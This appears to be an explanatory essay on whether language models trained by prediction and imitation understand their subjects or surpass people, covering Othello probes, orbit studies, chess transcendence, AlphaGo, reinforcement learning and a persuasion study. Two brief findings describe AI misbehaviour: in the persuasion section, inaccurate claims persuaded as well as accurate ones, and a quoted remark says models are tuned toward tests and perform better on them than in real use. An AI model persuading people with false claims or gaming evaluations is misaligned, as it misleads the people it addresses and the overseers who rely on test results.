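If everyone waits for someone else to experiment, there will be fewer improvements to copy. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* (2026) explains that economists expect people to explore too little when they can learn by watching others explore. Some experiments have found this and others haven't. *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West* reports that several groups of researchers have found that people copy less than would be best for them. This leaves those people worse off, but it may help everyone else by producing more improvements to copy.

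Selection can also go wrong. People who copy the successful may copy the wrong things about them, and Boyd and colleagues give the example of basketball star Michael Jordan advertising underwear. They add that a slight bias towards one kind of story, too small to detect in any one person, can have a strong effect after many retellings, which they think may help explain why belief in ghosts is so common. A copied belief can be old and widespread even if no one has ever checked it.

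The cases therefore support Boyd and colleagues' claim that copying can give people abilities that none of them fully understands, but not the idea that copying does this alone. In Lille, the students tried new arrangements of the weights, and a timer showed which ones were faster. Without any way to compare speeds, each student could still have copied the one before, but the wheels would probably have stopped improving.

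## The view that predicting people well requires knowing what they know

A student in the Lille experiment could copy the previous student's wheel without knowing why it was fast. If the researchers had instead shown her an untried arrangement of the weights and asked her to predict the wheel's speed, she would have had nothing to copy and would have needed to know something about wheels. Several people who build or study language models think pretraining is closer to this second task.

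Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Patel in March 2023 that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He reasoned that what people write depends on their thoughts, feelings and circumstances. He agreed that the model is learning statistics, but he thought it could compress them only by working out what in the world produces them.

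### Why predicting can be harder than writing

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. A person can write the line "8,633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model predicting the line gets the product first, so it has to find the factors, whereas it would only have to multiply if the primes came first. If the model gives each of the 21 two-digit primes the same probability, its penalty for "89" is −ln(1/21), or about 3.04. If it can factorise the number, the penalty is close to 0.

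Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes. Suppose a boy always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, so he writes 62 − 27 = 45. He makes this mistake without trying, but to predict that he will write 73 − 48 = 35, a model has to work out his rule and apply it. The model may also be able to calculate the right answer, 25. Yudkowsky compares it to an actress who can play a character's errors without being as error-prone herself.

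Writers also have more time. Someone may spend days on a paragraph, while the model predicts each token in a fixed number of internal steps. And writers often just record what happened. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of medical case histories, where a doctor only has to see that a patient recovered, but a model has to predict the recovery from the symptoms and the treatment.

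A school laboratory report shows what lowers the penalty. A student dissolves 5.84 grams of table salt in water, adds plenty of silver nitrate, then filters, dries and weighs the white powder that forms. The calculated weight is 14.3 grams, but her report ends with the weight she read off the scales, 14.1 grams. The table treats this number as a single token and lists made-up but reasonable probabilities that four predictors assign to it.

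| What the predictor has to go on | Probability of "14.1" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Some weight between 0.1 and 100.0 grams comes next | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| The chemistry, which makes it nearly certain of 14.3 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| The chemistry, and the fact that students lose a little powder on the filter paper | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| A memory of hundreds of reports on this same experiment | 0.2 | 1.61 |

The third predictor does well because it models both the reaction and the student, which is what Sutskever had in mind. Sutton's distinction between what a person would say and what will happen matters less here because an honest student writes down what happened.

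### From the best predictor to a trained model

The fourth predictor does just as well without any chemistry. Their predictions would differ only if the teacher halved the salt. The third predictor would then expect about 7 grams, while the fourth would still expect 14. Training on only the original reports would not favour either predictor. Block's machine is the extreme case of the fourth method, since it looks up every reply.

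Even if the best possible predictor would need to know chemistry, it does not follow that a particular trained model knows any. Training lowers the average penalty across all tokens, and rare subjects contribute little to that average. If one token in 10,000 reports a laboratory result, cutting the penalty on those tokens from 6.91 to 1.61 lowers the average by about 0.0005. A model might lower the average more by getting slightly better at predicting common words.

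One of Yudkowsky's own examples shows the gap between what perfect prediction requires and what language models learn. A hash function turns text into a code that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Some web pages give the code before the text, so predicting the text perfectly would require reversing the function. Nobody thinks that training on such pages has taught language models to do this.

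Readers made a similar complaint in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, that its title describes what GPTs are while its arguments concern what their training rewards. They also disputed his statement that the training task is "harder than being an actual human", since people also face tasks with no upper limit on performance. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant only that human-level ability isn't enough to do the prediction task perfectly. That is true, but one reader pointed out that it is true of practically every task, including chess. It does counter the view that a model must stop improving at the level of the people who wrote its training text, but it doesn't show what a model has learned.

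In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander compares pretraining to predictive coding, a theory that the brain learns by predicting what it will sense next. If the theory is right, learning to predict can produce a mind with a model of the world. But that doesn't show that any given language model has learned such a model, so researchers have tried to check by looking inside language models.

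### A board that nobody described

The best-known attempt uses Othello, a two-player game with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. It starts with four discs in the middle of an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Because a disc can change colour many times in a game, someone who hears only the names of the squares played will struggle to say which moves are legal unless she keeps track of the board.

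Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from games of Othello. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. The researchers didn't give it the rules or show it a board. They then checked its first choice of move at every point in games it had not seen. Before training, 93.29% of these choices were illegal. Training on about 112,000 championship games reduced this to 5.17%, and training instead on 20 million games of random legal moves reduced it to 0.01%.

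To test whether the model had memorised games, they trained another on 20 million games that never used one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. On games it could not have seen, this model's error rate was only 0.02%. The four openings are mirror images of one another, but the model could use that only if it had learned which squares mirror which.

The researchers then looked for the board in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while making a prediction. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the activations. At the best layer, the probe got about 1.7% of the squares wrong. A similar probe on an untrained model got about 26% wrong.

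A probe can find information that the model never uses. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the example of a crow that listens at a window as two people play Othello and call out their moves. The crow starts calling out moves too, nearly all of them legal. Then someone finds two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches the board. If you swapped one of the seeds and the crow's next call suited the altered grid, you could conclude that the crow was using the grid.

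Li and colleagues did the equivalent by altering the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves missed, from 2.68 to 0.12. Some of the boards could not arise in any legal game, so the model could not have taken the answers from a memorised game. For those boards, the edit reduced the errors from 2.59 to 0.06.

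According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the original probes were complex enough that they might have worked out the board themselves. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, can do much less, but they had performed badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why. The earlier researchers had looked for black and white discs, but the model recorded which discs belonged to the player about to move. When Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours", a linear probe identified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for black and white. They could also flip a disc in the model's internal board by adding a fixed set of numbers to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

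They also found a shortcut. From about the middle of the game, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got the whole board right. Late in a game, most empty squares are legal moves, so a few simple clues may be enough to predict them. Editing the model's internal board still changed its moves at this stage, so it seems to use both the board and the shortcut.

*MetaOthello* (2026) tested how far the result extends by training models on more than one set of rules. In one pair of games, edits based on the board probe for the ordinary rules worked about as well on the other game's boards. This suggests that the model uses much of the same internal board for both games.

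The Othello result is good evidence that such a model does more than store sequences, but people have drawn larger conclusions from it. The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited it to support the view that language models build world models and to some extent understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the model acquired a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. It adds that a system can reason well with a model it already has and still lack a way of getting another one. For example, the crow might be unable to work out the new game if the players switched to draughts.

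### An orbit without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His method predicted planets' positions very well but didn't explain why they moved in ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learned to predict orbits would go from Kepler's kind of knowledge to Newton's.

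A language model with 109 million parameters was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems, written as lists of coordinates. It predicted planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. R² is the share of variation a prediction accounts for, and 1 is a perfect score.

They then trained the same model a little further, to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Next, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. For one sample of solar systems, the program found a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none close to Newton's. When the researchers applied the same procedure to a simple predictor that had the true masses, positions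 and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

The comparison put the language model at some disadvantage because it had to infer the masses from the orbits, and a small planet's mass has almost no effect on its path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the model two true forces from each orbit in the test. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, where both masses affect the paths, and got another meaningless formula.

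### How both results can be true

Li and colleagues showed that their model represented the board internally and used that representation for the task it was trained on, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a model relies on when it has to learn a new task from a few examples.

Vafa and colleagues also ran their test on Othello models. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a model to predict the labels from 100 labelled lists of moves. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two lists that lead to the same board, and should not consistently give different boards the same label. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a language model that already predicted Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A copy without that earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to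 predict moves had not helped.

The model mostly confused boards that allow the same next moves. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they had different ones. When the researchers trained other models to draw the board, the drawn boards were often wrong but still allowed the right legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models recover "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

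They also report a result more favourable to the models, from a separate test in which the language model learned to identify which player had more discs on the board. It was right 95.6% of the time if it had first learned to predict moves, and 75.4% if it had not. So the internal board helps with some new tasks, even though the model doesn't rely on it consistently when it has few examples.

The orbits need a further explanation, because a model can predict them well without knowing about gravity, whereas predicting Othello moves well requires keeping track of most of the board. In their main simulation, Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another, so every path was an exact ellipse. A model that had learned to continue an ellipse would not have predicted the orbits any better by learning Newton's law of gravity.

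Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that they could steer a model towards either method by changing how many past positions it could see. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. With 2, it has too little of the curve to fit. But 2 are enough for Newton's method, because

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

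Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance gives an acceleration of 1. The time step is 0.2. One step ago the planet was at (0.9801, −0.1987), and it is now at (1, 0). If it carried on in a straight line at the same speed, it would reach (1.0199, 0.1987). Gravity pulls it inwards by 1 × 0.2², or 0.04, to (0.9799, 0.1987). The correct position is (0.9801, 0.1987).

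Liu and colleagues then used linear probes to look for the quantities each method needs. The table gives the approximate R² of the best probe.

| | Forces | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| Model that sees 2 positions | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| Model that sees 100 positions | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model that saw 100 positions also predicted better over long stretches, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to small errors. This is awkward for Sutskever's argument, because lower prediction error came with Kepler's description, and the researchers got Newton's only by removing information that the easier method needed. Knowing that planets move in ellipses is still real knowledge, but it wouldn't help anyone work out the path of a rocket that fires its engine midway through its flight.

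Liu and colleagues also think the original model had a more basic problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, and the model had no information at the start of training that token 3,500 lies next to token 3,501. It learned only a rough map of where the tokens were (an R² of about 0.86), and it couldn't calculate gravity without measuring distance. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using ordinary numbers instead of tokens. But they only probed for forces and did not edit them as Li and colleagues edited the board. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that their model contained the forces than that it used them.

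### When a model memorises and when it generalises

Liu and colleagues also studied how a model learns such a map. They trained small models to predict points along simple waves, and measured how well the models placed the tokens in order. When a model had only 10,000 tokens of training data, its map and its predictions for new waves improved at first, then got worse as the model began to memorise its examples at the expense of the general pattern. Its predictions became much less accurate for new waves than for the waves it had trained on.

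With more data, the maps improved. If D is the amount of training data and V is the number of different tokens, they found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. The formula comes from very small models, so its numbers should not be applied to commercial ones. But it may help explain why a model might generalise well about a subject covered in millions of pages and only repeat phrases about one covered in ten.

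Studies of the calculations inside models show a similar mixture. Vafa and colleagues cite separate studies of Othello and arithmetic that found "bags of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules that together usually give the right answer. A person using such rules might add 36 and 59 by noticing that the answer must end in 5 and be near 100. She would be working out the answer rather than remembering it, but without carrying out the full method taught in school.

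*Agentic Large Language Models* describes how a language model writes a rhyming couplet. At the end of the first line, the model activates features for words that could end the second, then uses them to shape the words in between. So a model that produces one token at a time can still represent where a sentence is going. Training that only penalised errors on the next token could have favoured this planning, because a writer who plans a rhyme chooses earlier words to suit it.

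The orbit study includes a small test of three commercial models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data surely included Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues gave each model 450 positions of a planet, along with the force at 10 of them, and asked for the force at the others. They did not say that the numbers were forces. In the published sample prompt, the number is 2.908 × 10⁻⁵ when the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) and 2.909 × 10⁻⁵ when it is at (−26.04, −7.08). Multiplying each number by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 both times. Anyone who noticed this could calculate all the missing numbers, including 3.23 × 10⁻⁵ for the last position, (−20.28, −15.66).

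Most of the models' predictions were poor. Like Ana, they could presumably recite the law, but they didn't recognise where it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and its results for models from 2025 don't show how later models would do.

Sutskever has become more cautious. In November 2025 he told Patel that models generalised inadequately. He thought this might help explain why models did so much better on tests than in real use, especially since developers sometimes design the reinforcement learning with the tests in mind.

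Gilestro thinks findings like the Othello board make it hard to call language models mere mimics, though he accepts that these findings don't settle whether the models understand. He makes his strongest claims about finished systems with tools and memory, and very few about models that have only been pretrained. The Othello model was trained on prediction alone, so the result supports a stronger claim than he needs, but only for one simple game.

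The results show that training on prediction can give a model more than copies of its text, but they don't justify assuming that a model that predicts a subject well has the theory an expert would use. It has probably learned whatever most easily predicted its training data. Sometimes that is a usable model of the situation, as in Othello, and sometimes it is a fitted curve, a set of narrow rules or memorized text. To find out which, someone has to change the case, as the teacher does by halving the salt, or look inside the model.

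### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even a perfect predictor of text might miss what people never put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term "tacit knowledge" for what people know but can't fully tell. A baker, for example, can feel when dough is ready but may be unable to say what she feels. If nobody can write this down, it seems that no model can learn it from text. The computer scientist Peter Denning raises a broader doubt in his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*. He asks which parts of human intelligence we should not mistake for computation, according to Sandle's review, *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?* (2026).

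One reply is that unwritten knowledge can leave traces. The lists of Othello moves didn't include the board, but the board affected every move, and the model recovered most of it. The baker's sense of touch also affects what she does and writes. She tells one apprentice to knead for two more minutes and another to stop. People post photographs of flat loaves and ask what went wrong. Videos show how far good dough stretches before it tears, and a mixer could record how hard its motor works. A model trained on all this might learn to tell when dough is ready without touching it.

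The reply has limits. A list of Othello moves determines the board, but no collection of recipes determines how dough feels. If one baker judges dough by touch and another by smell, but they leave identical records, no model could infer from those records which baker used which method. Even when a record does determine the answer, as with the hash codes, the record can still be useless in practice.

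How much this matters depends on the task. A model that gives advice about flat loaves may not need to know how dough feels, but a robot that kneads dough needs some substitute for that knowledge, such as a pressure sensor and practice with real dough.

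## Whether an imitator can surpass those it imitates

Suppose a model did learn everything bakers know, including what they never put into words. Many people would still expect it to bake no better than the bakers, because it learned by copying them.

1. Imitative training rewards a model for producing what people would have produced.
2. A model that became perfect at this would do as people do.
3. People do not perform at a superhuman level.
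4. So imitation cannot make a model superhuman, however much text and computing power developers use.

This is the ceiling argument. Yudkowsky's point that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it doesn't answer it, because the argument is about what the model does, not what it knows. Like an actress who is cleverer than her character but still speaks the character's lines, a model could be more intelligent than the people it imitates and still write only what they would write.

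Sutskever gave a different answer in his 2023 interview with Patel, suggesting that we ask the model what a person of great insight and ability would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might be able to extrapolate from the people who do. This could work if the text shows how behaviour changes as people become more able. For example, if stronger chess players make steadily fewer blunders, a model might continue the trend a little beyond the strongest player it has seen. But if it continued the trend wrongly, nothing in its training text would correct it.

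### What "superhuman" can mean

Whether a model is superhuman depends on which people we compare it with. Suppose three friends and a model take a quiz with 10 questions on each of three subjects.

| | Sport | History | Music | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports fan | 9 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| History teacher | 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| Musician | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| Model | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| The friends as a team | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

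The model easily beats each friend overall. In every subject, it beats the average friend but loses to the friend who is best at that subject. It also loses to the team overall. Two people could therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether the model is superhuman.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three ways to surpass human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing one. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly cleverer, so it might grasp ideas that no person could, much as people grasp ideas that no chimpanzee could. The model's breadth in the quiz is closest to the collective form, because one system does what would otherwise take a group.

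The ceiling argument is most plausible for quality, but it doesn't rule out an imitator that works faster than the people it imitates. A perfect copy of a good translator that ran a thousand times as fast would finish four years of her work in a day, though it wouldn't translate any sentence better than she does.

### Following the majority

A model can also beat its sources without being faster, because it copies many people who make different mistakes. Suppose that in every chess position 60% of players find the right move, and the rest split evenly between two wrong ones. A model that learns these proportions and picks moves to match is right 60% of the time. Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 raises this to about 82%. If the model always plays the most common move, it is right every time, although nobody it learned from plays perfectly.

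Playing the most common move fails wherever most players make the same mistake. Suppose that one position in five contains a trap that catches 60% of players, and that 60% of players find the right move in the other positions. A model that always plays the most common move falls into every trap, so it is right in 80% of positions. That is better than the typical player, who is right in 56%, but worse than an expert who is right in 90%.

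Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this idea into a proof. They say that a model transcends its sources if its average reward is higher than that of the best expert who produced its training data. They assume unlimited data, and that every expert is equally likely to have supplied the answer in any given situation. With k experts, the model that fits the data best gives answer y in situation x the probability

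f(y | x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y | x),

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives that answer. If the model samples in proportion to these probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards. An average can't be higher than the highest number in it, so the model can't beat the best expert. Under these assumptions, the ceiling argument is correct about a model that samples at a temperature of 1.

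Zhang and colleagues then prove that the model can beat the best expert at low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most common answer would also beat that expert. This can happen even with a single expert. If she knows the right move but sometimes picks one at random, the right move is still her most common choice, and the model can avoid her random errors.

The researchers tested the theory by training small language models, with 50 million parameters each, on games from the chess site Lichess. The models saw only the written moves and results, not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. To calculate each model's rating, they had it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of strength.

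At a temperature of 0.001, which is close to always choosing the most likely token, the first two models reached ratings of around 1500. The first was closer to 1450, which is 450 points above the best player it had learned from. By the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage would score about 93% against the weaker one. At a temperature of 1, the models did not surpass the players they had learned from, as expected from the proof.

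The third model did not clearly surpass its sources even at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that random errors alone don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000 players. The stronger group's moves were less varied in positions that came up often, which fits this explanation, but three models are too few to establish it.

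The gains also came mainly from a few positions. The researchers found that lowering the temperature in the first model's games raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if the model was mostly avoiding occasional blunders.

Lichess starts new players at a rating of 1500, so these models were superhuman only compared with the people they had copied. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

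### Knowing whom to copy, and combining what they know

Three of the same researchers extended the theory in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The paper calls the chess result "skill denoising" and adds two other ways an imitator can surpass its sources.

The first is skill selection, which works when people write mostly about what they know. Suppose the friend who knows a subject wrote 90% of the text about it, and the other two wrote the rest. A model that copies this mixture averages 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 = 8.4 out of 10 in each subject, or about 25 out of 30 overall, compared with 15 for each friend. The model doesn't need a low temperature, because the experts already wrote most of the text on their subjects. The earlier proof doesn't apply, since it assumed that every expert was equally likely to have answered each question.

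The other is skill generalization, in which a model combines knowledge that no single source had. One person might know only that a composer was born in a certain town, and another might know only who founded the town. Neither could say who founded the composer's birthplace, but a model that learned from both might.

To test all three, Abreu and colleagues invented many facts about fictional people and places, so the models could not have seen them before. They then generated text from simulated experts who each knew some of the facts.

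In the denoising test, 100 experts each got 20% of the facts right. Their mistakes were random, so they rarely agreed on a wrong answer, and a model trained on their text answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. In the selection test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. The model's accuracy was close to perfect when there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

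Combining facts from different experts was harder. A model with a billion parameters, trained on 80,000 examples each linking two facts that the same expert knew, answered 34% of these questions correctly. Guessing from which names often appear together would have scored 20%. Varied wording in the training text raised the model's score to 37%, and letting it write out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town, raised it to more than 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem back into skill selection, because an expert knows the answer to each step.

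These experiments show that step 2 of the ceiling argument is ambiguous, because a model that "does as people do" may be copying a mixture of people that is better than any of them. But the simulated experts already had all the facts between them, so the models beat the best individual but not the group as a whole. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

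A model could still achieve a lot by combining what it has learned from people. Cara's proof that there are infinitely many primes combines facts she learned at school. But she could also check whether the proof worked, whereas imitation only lets a model check its answer by comparing it with what people tend to say.

### Learning from results

A model trained on a score can surpass the people it imitates because the score doesn't depend on what they would have done. In the position with the trap, 60% of players choose the losing move, and a model that copies the majority will choose it too. If the model also plays games out from that position and is scored on who wins, the less popular move will score higher on average. Training can then make that move more likely, as long as the model sometimes plays it.

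The best-known example is AlphaGo, a program DeepMind built to play the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves of strong human players from about 30 million positions, and got 57% right. The developers then had it play against earlier versions of itself and strengthened the choices that led to wins. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one that had only learned to imitate. The developers also trained a network to estimate who was winning, and combined the networks with a search through possible moves.

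In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game surprised the professionals watching, some of whom thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human would play the move at about 1 in 10,000, so a program that only imitated people would almost never have played it. AlphaGo chose the move based on its search and what it had learned by playing against itself. The program could still be wrong, and Lee won the fourth game after an unexpected move of his own.

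AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, used no human games. It was given only the rules, began by playing at random, and learned by playing against itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. For comparison, DeepMind trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but it was a much weaker player.

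Results like these are behind what Sutton calls the bitter lesson. In his 2019 essay of that name, he argued that building human knowledge into programs helped at first, but progress then slowed, and more general methods that could use growing computing power overtook those programs. He named search and learning as the two most important of these methods, and gave examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

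It isn't obvious what the lesson implies for language models, because they use a general method and enormous computing power, as Sutton recommends, but learn from human knowledge. AlphaGo shows that a program can start with human games and still surpass people. AlphaGo Zero shows that human games were unnecessary in Go, where a computer can play millions of games and always determine who won. Few tasks are like this. *SARL* (2026), a paper on training without checkable answers, calls current methods' dependence on them a "bottleneck of verifiability".

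### Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

Answers in mathematics and programming can be scored reliably, so we might expect reinforcement learning to take language models beyond their human sources in these fields. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current methods mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do.

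They used a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of a model's k attempts is correct. Suppose a test has two problems, and the chance of solving each in a single attempt is as follows.

| | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

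The training has made the model far more useful to someone who asks each question once, but it can no longer solve problem B, which it used to solve about once in 50 attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern, usually in a milder form, with several families of models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts per problem, but the base models, which had not had this training, overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The base models could also already produce the solutions that the trained models wrote.

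With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved on one test. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result on that test, although the sample is small.

Yue and colleagues contrast this with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions that a stronger model wrote, and which did add new ways of reasoning. In their experiments, imitation extended what a model could do, while learning from results only made it more reliable. This is the reverse of what one would expect from the history of Go. They attribute this limit on learning from results to current methods, not to reinforcement learning in general, and recommend more training, better exploration and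 tasks with many rounds of feedback.

Others have disputed the finding. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies reporting that longer, carefully controlled training can extend what a model can solve, and that the training looks better when researchers judge the reasoning as well as the final answer.

Cai and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns least from problems slightly too hard for it, because it learns nothing when all its attempts fail. They gave each model up to 256 attempts at every problem to find its limit. Then they picked 10 problems it could solve only after many attempts and 10 it had just failed to solve, and trained it on a teacher's solutions to these 20. Finally, they trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning on a wider set of problems. They repeated the process three times.

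They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using three mathematics tests. It raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the teacher lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points, much as Yue and colleagues would have expected.

This is good evidence that training can move a model's limit, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning alone can, because the model first learned the new ways of reasoning by imitating the teacher. The study also used small models, so it doesn't show what much longer training does to the leading ones.

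The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable one is also less clear for long tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it will almost certainly fail a pass@256 test. If training raises its reliability to 99% per step, it will complete the task 37% of the time. It has learned no new step, but it can now often complete a task it almost always failed before. A person who learns to play a long piano piece without mistakes has gained an ability in the same sense.

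A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can recognise the correct attempt. A proof checker can find the one correct proof among 256, but 256 diagnoses don't help a patient who can't tell which one is correct. When correct answers are hard to recognise, making a model reliable may matter more than increasing the number of things it can occasionally do.

### Debate champions and fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with skilled people. In the first three studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated it again. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders shifted opinion, compared with a chat about something else, and how much further the AI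 shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. This coaching may have helped them slightly, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

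In a fourth study, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's lead in the debates seems to have come from speed and volume. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0. The number of factual claims a persuader made strongly predicted success, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

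The study therefore supports the claim that AI can beat the best individuals at persuading strangers by text, but mainly through speed, in Bostrom's sense. At human speed, the AI was about as persuasive as elite debaters and about twice as persuasive as ordinary people. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test the AI against debaters writing replies as a team, so we don't know how it would compare with a group.

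The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three studies again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The results also don't show what imitation achieves by itself, because the models had further training after they learned to imitate.

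### A program rewritten in eleven days

Bun is a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. It had 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig, and had recurring memory errors that another language, Rust, is designed to prevent. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all of the code into Rust in May 2026. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the model's success.

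He first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust. Up to about 64 copies of Claude then worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for faults, and another corrected them. The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors. The copies fixed these, then worked through Bun's existing tests until all of them passed, 11 days after the start.

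According to Bun's own account, the computing would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices, and three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. That would make the project about 33 times as fast in calendar time, but the figure relies on Sumner's estimate, and nobody did the job by hand for comparison. There is independent evidence that people are using the result. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files from the new version of Bun.

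The case supports a claim about speed and about many copies working together, but it does not show that Claude can write code no engineer could. The old program specified what the new one should do, more than a million automatic checks showed whether it did, and Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the work and correcting the instructions. The speed still made a practical difference, since Sumner says the team would never have stopped other work for a year to do the work by hand.

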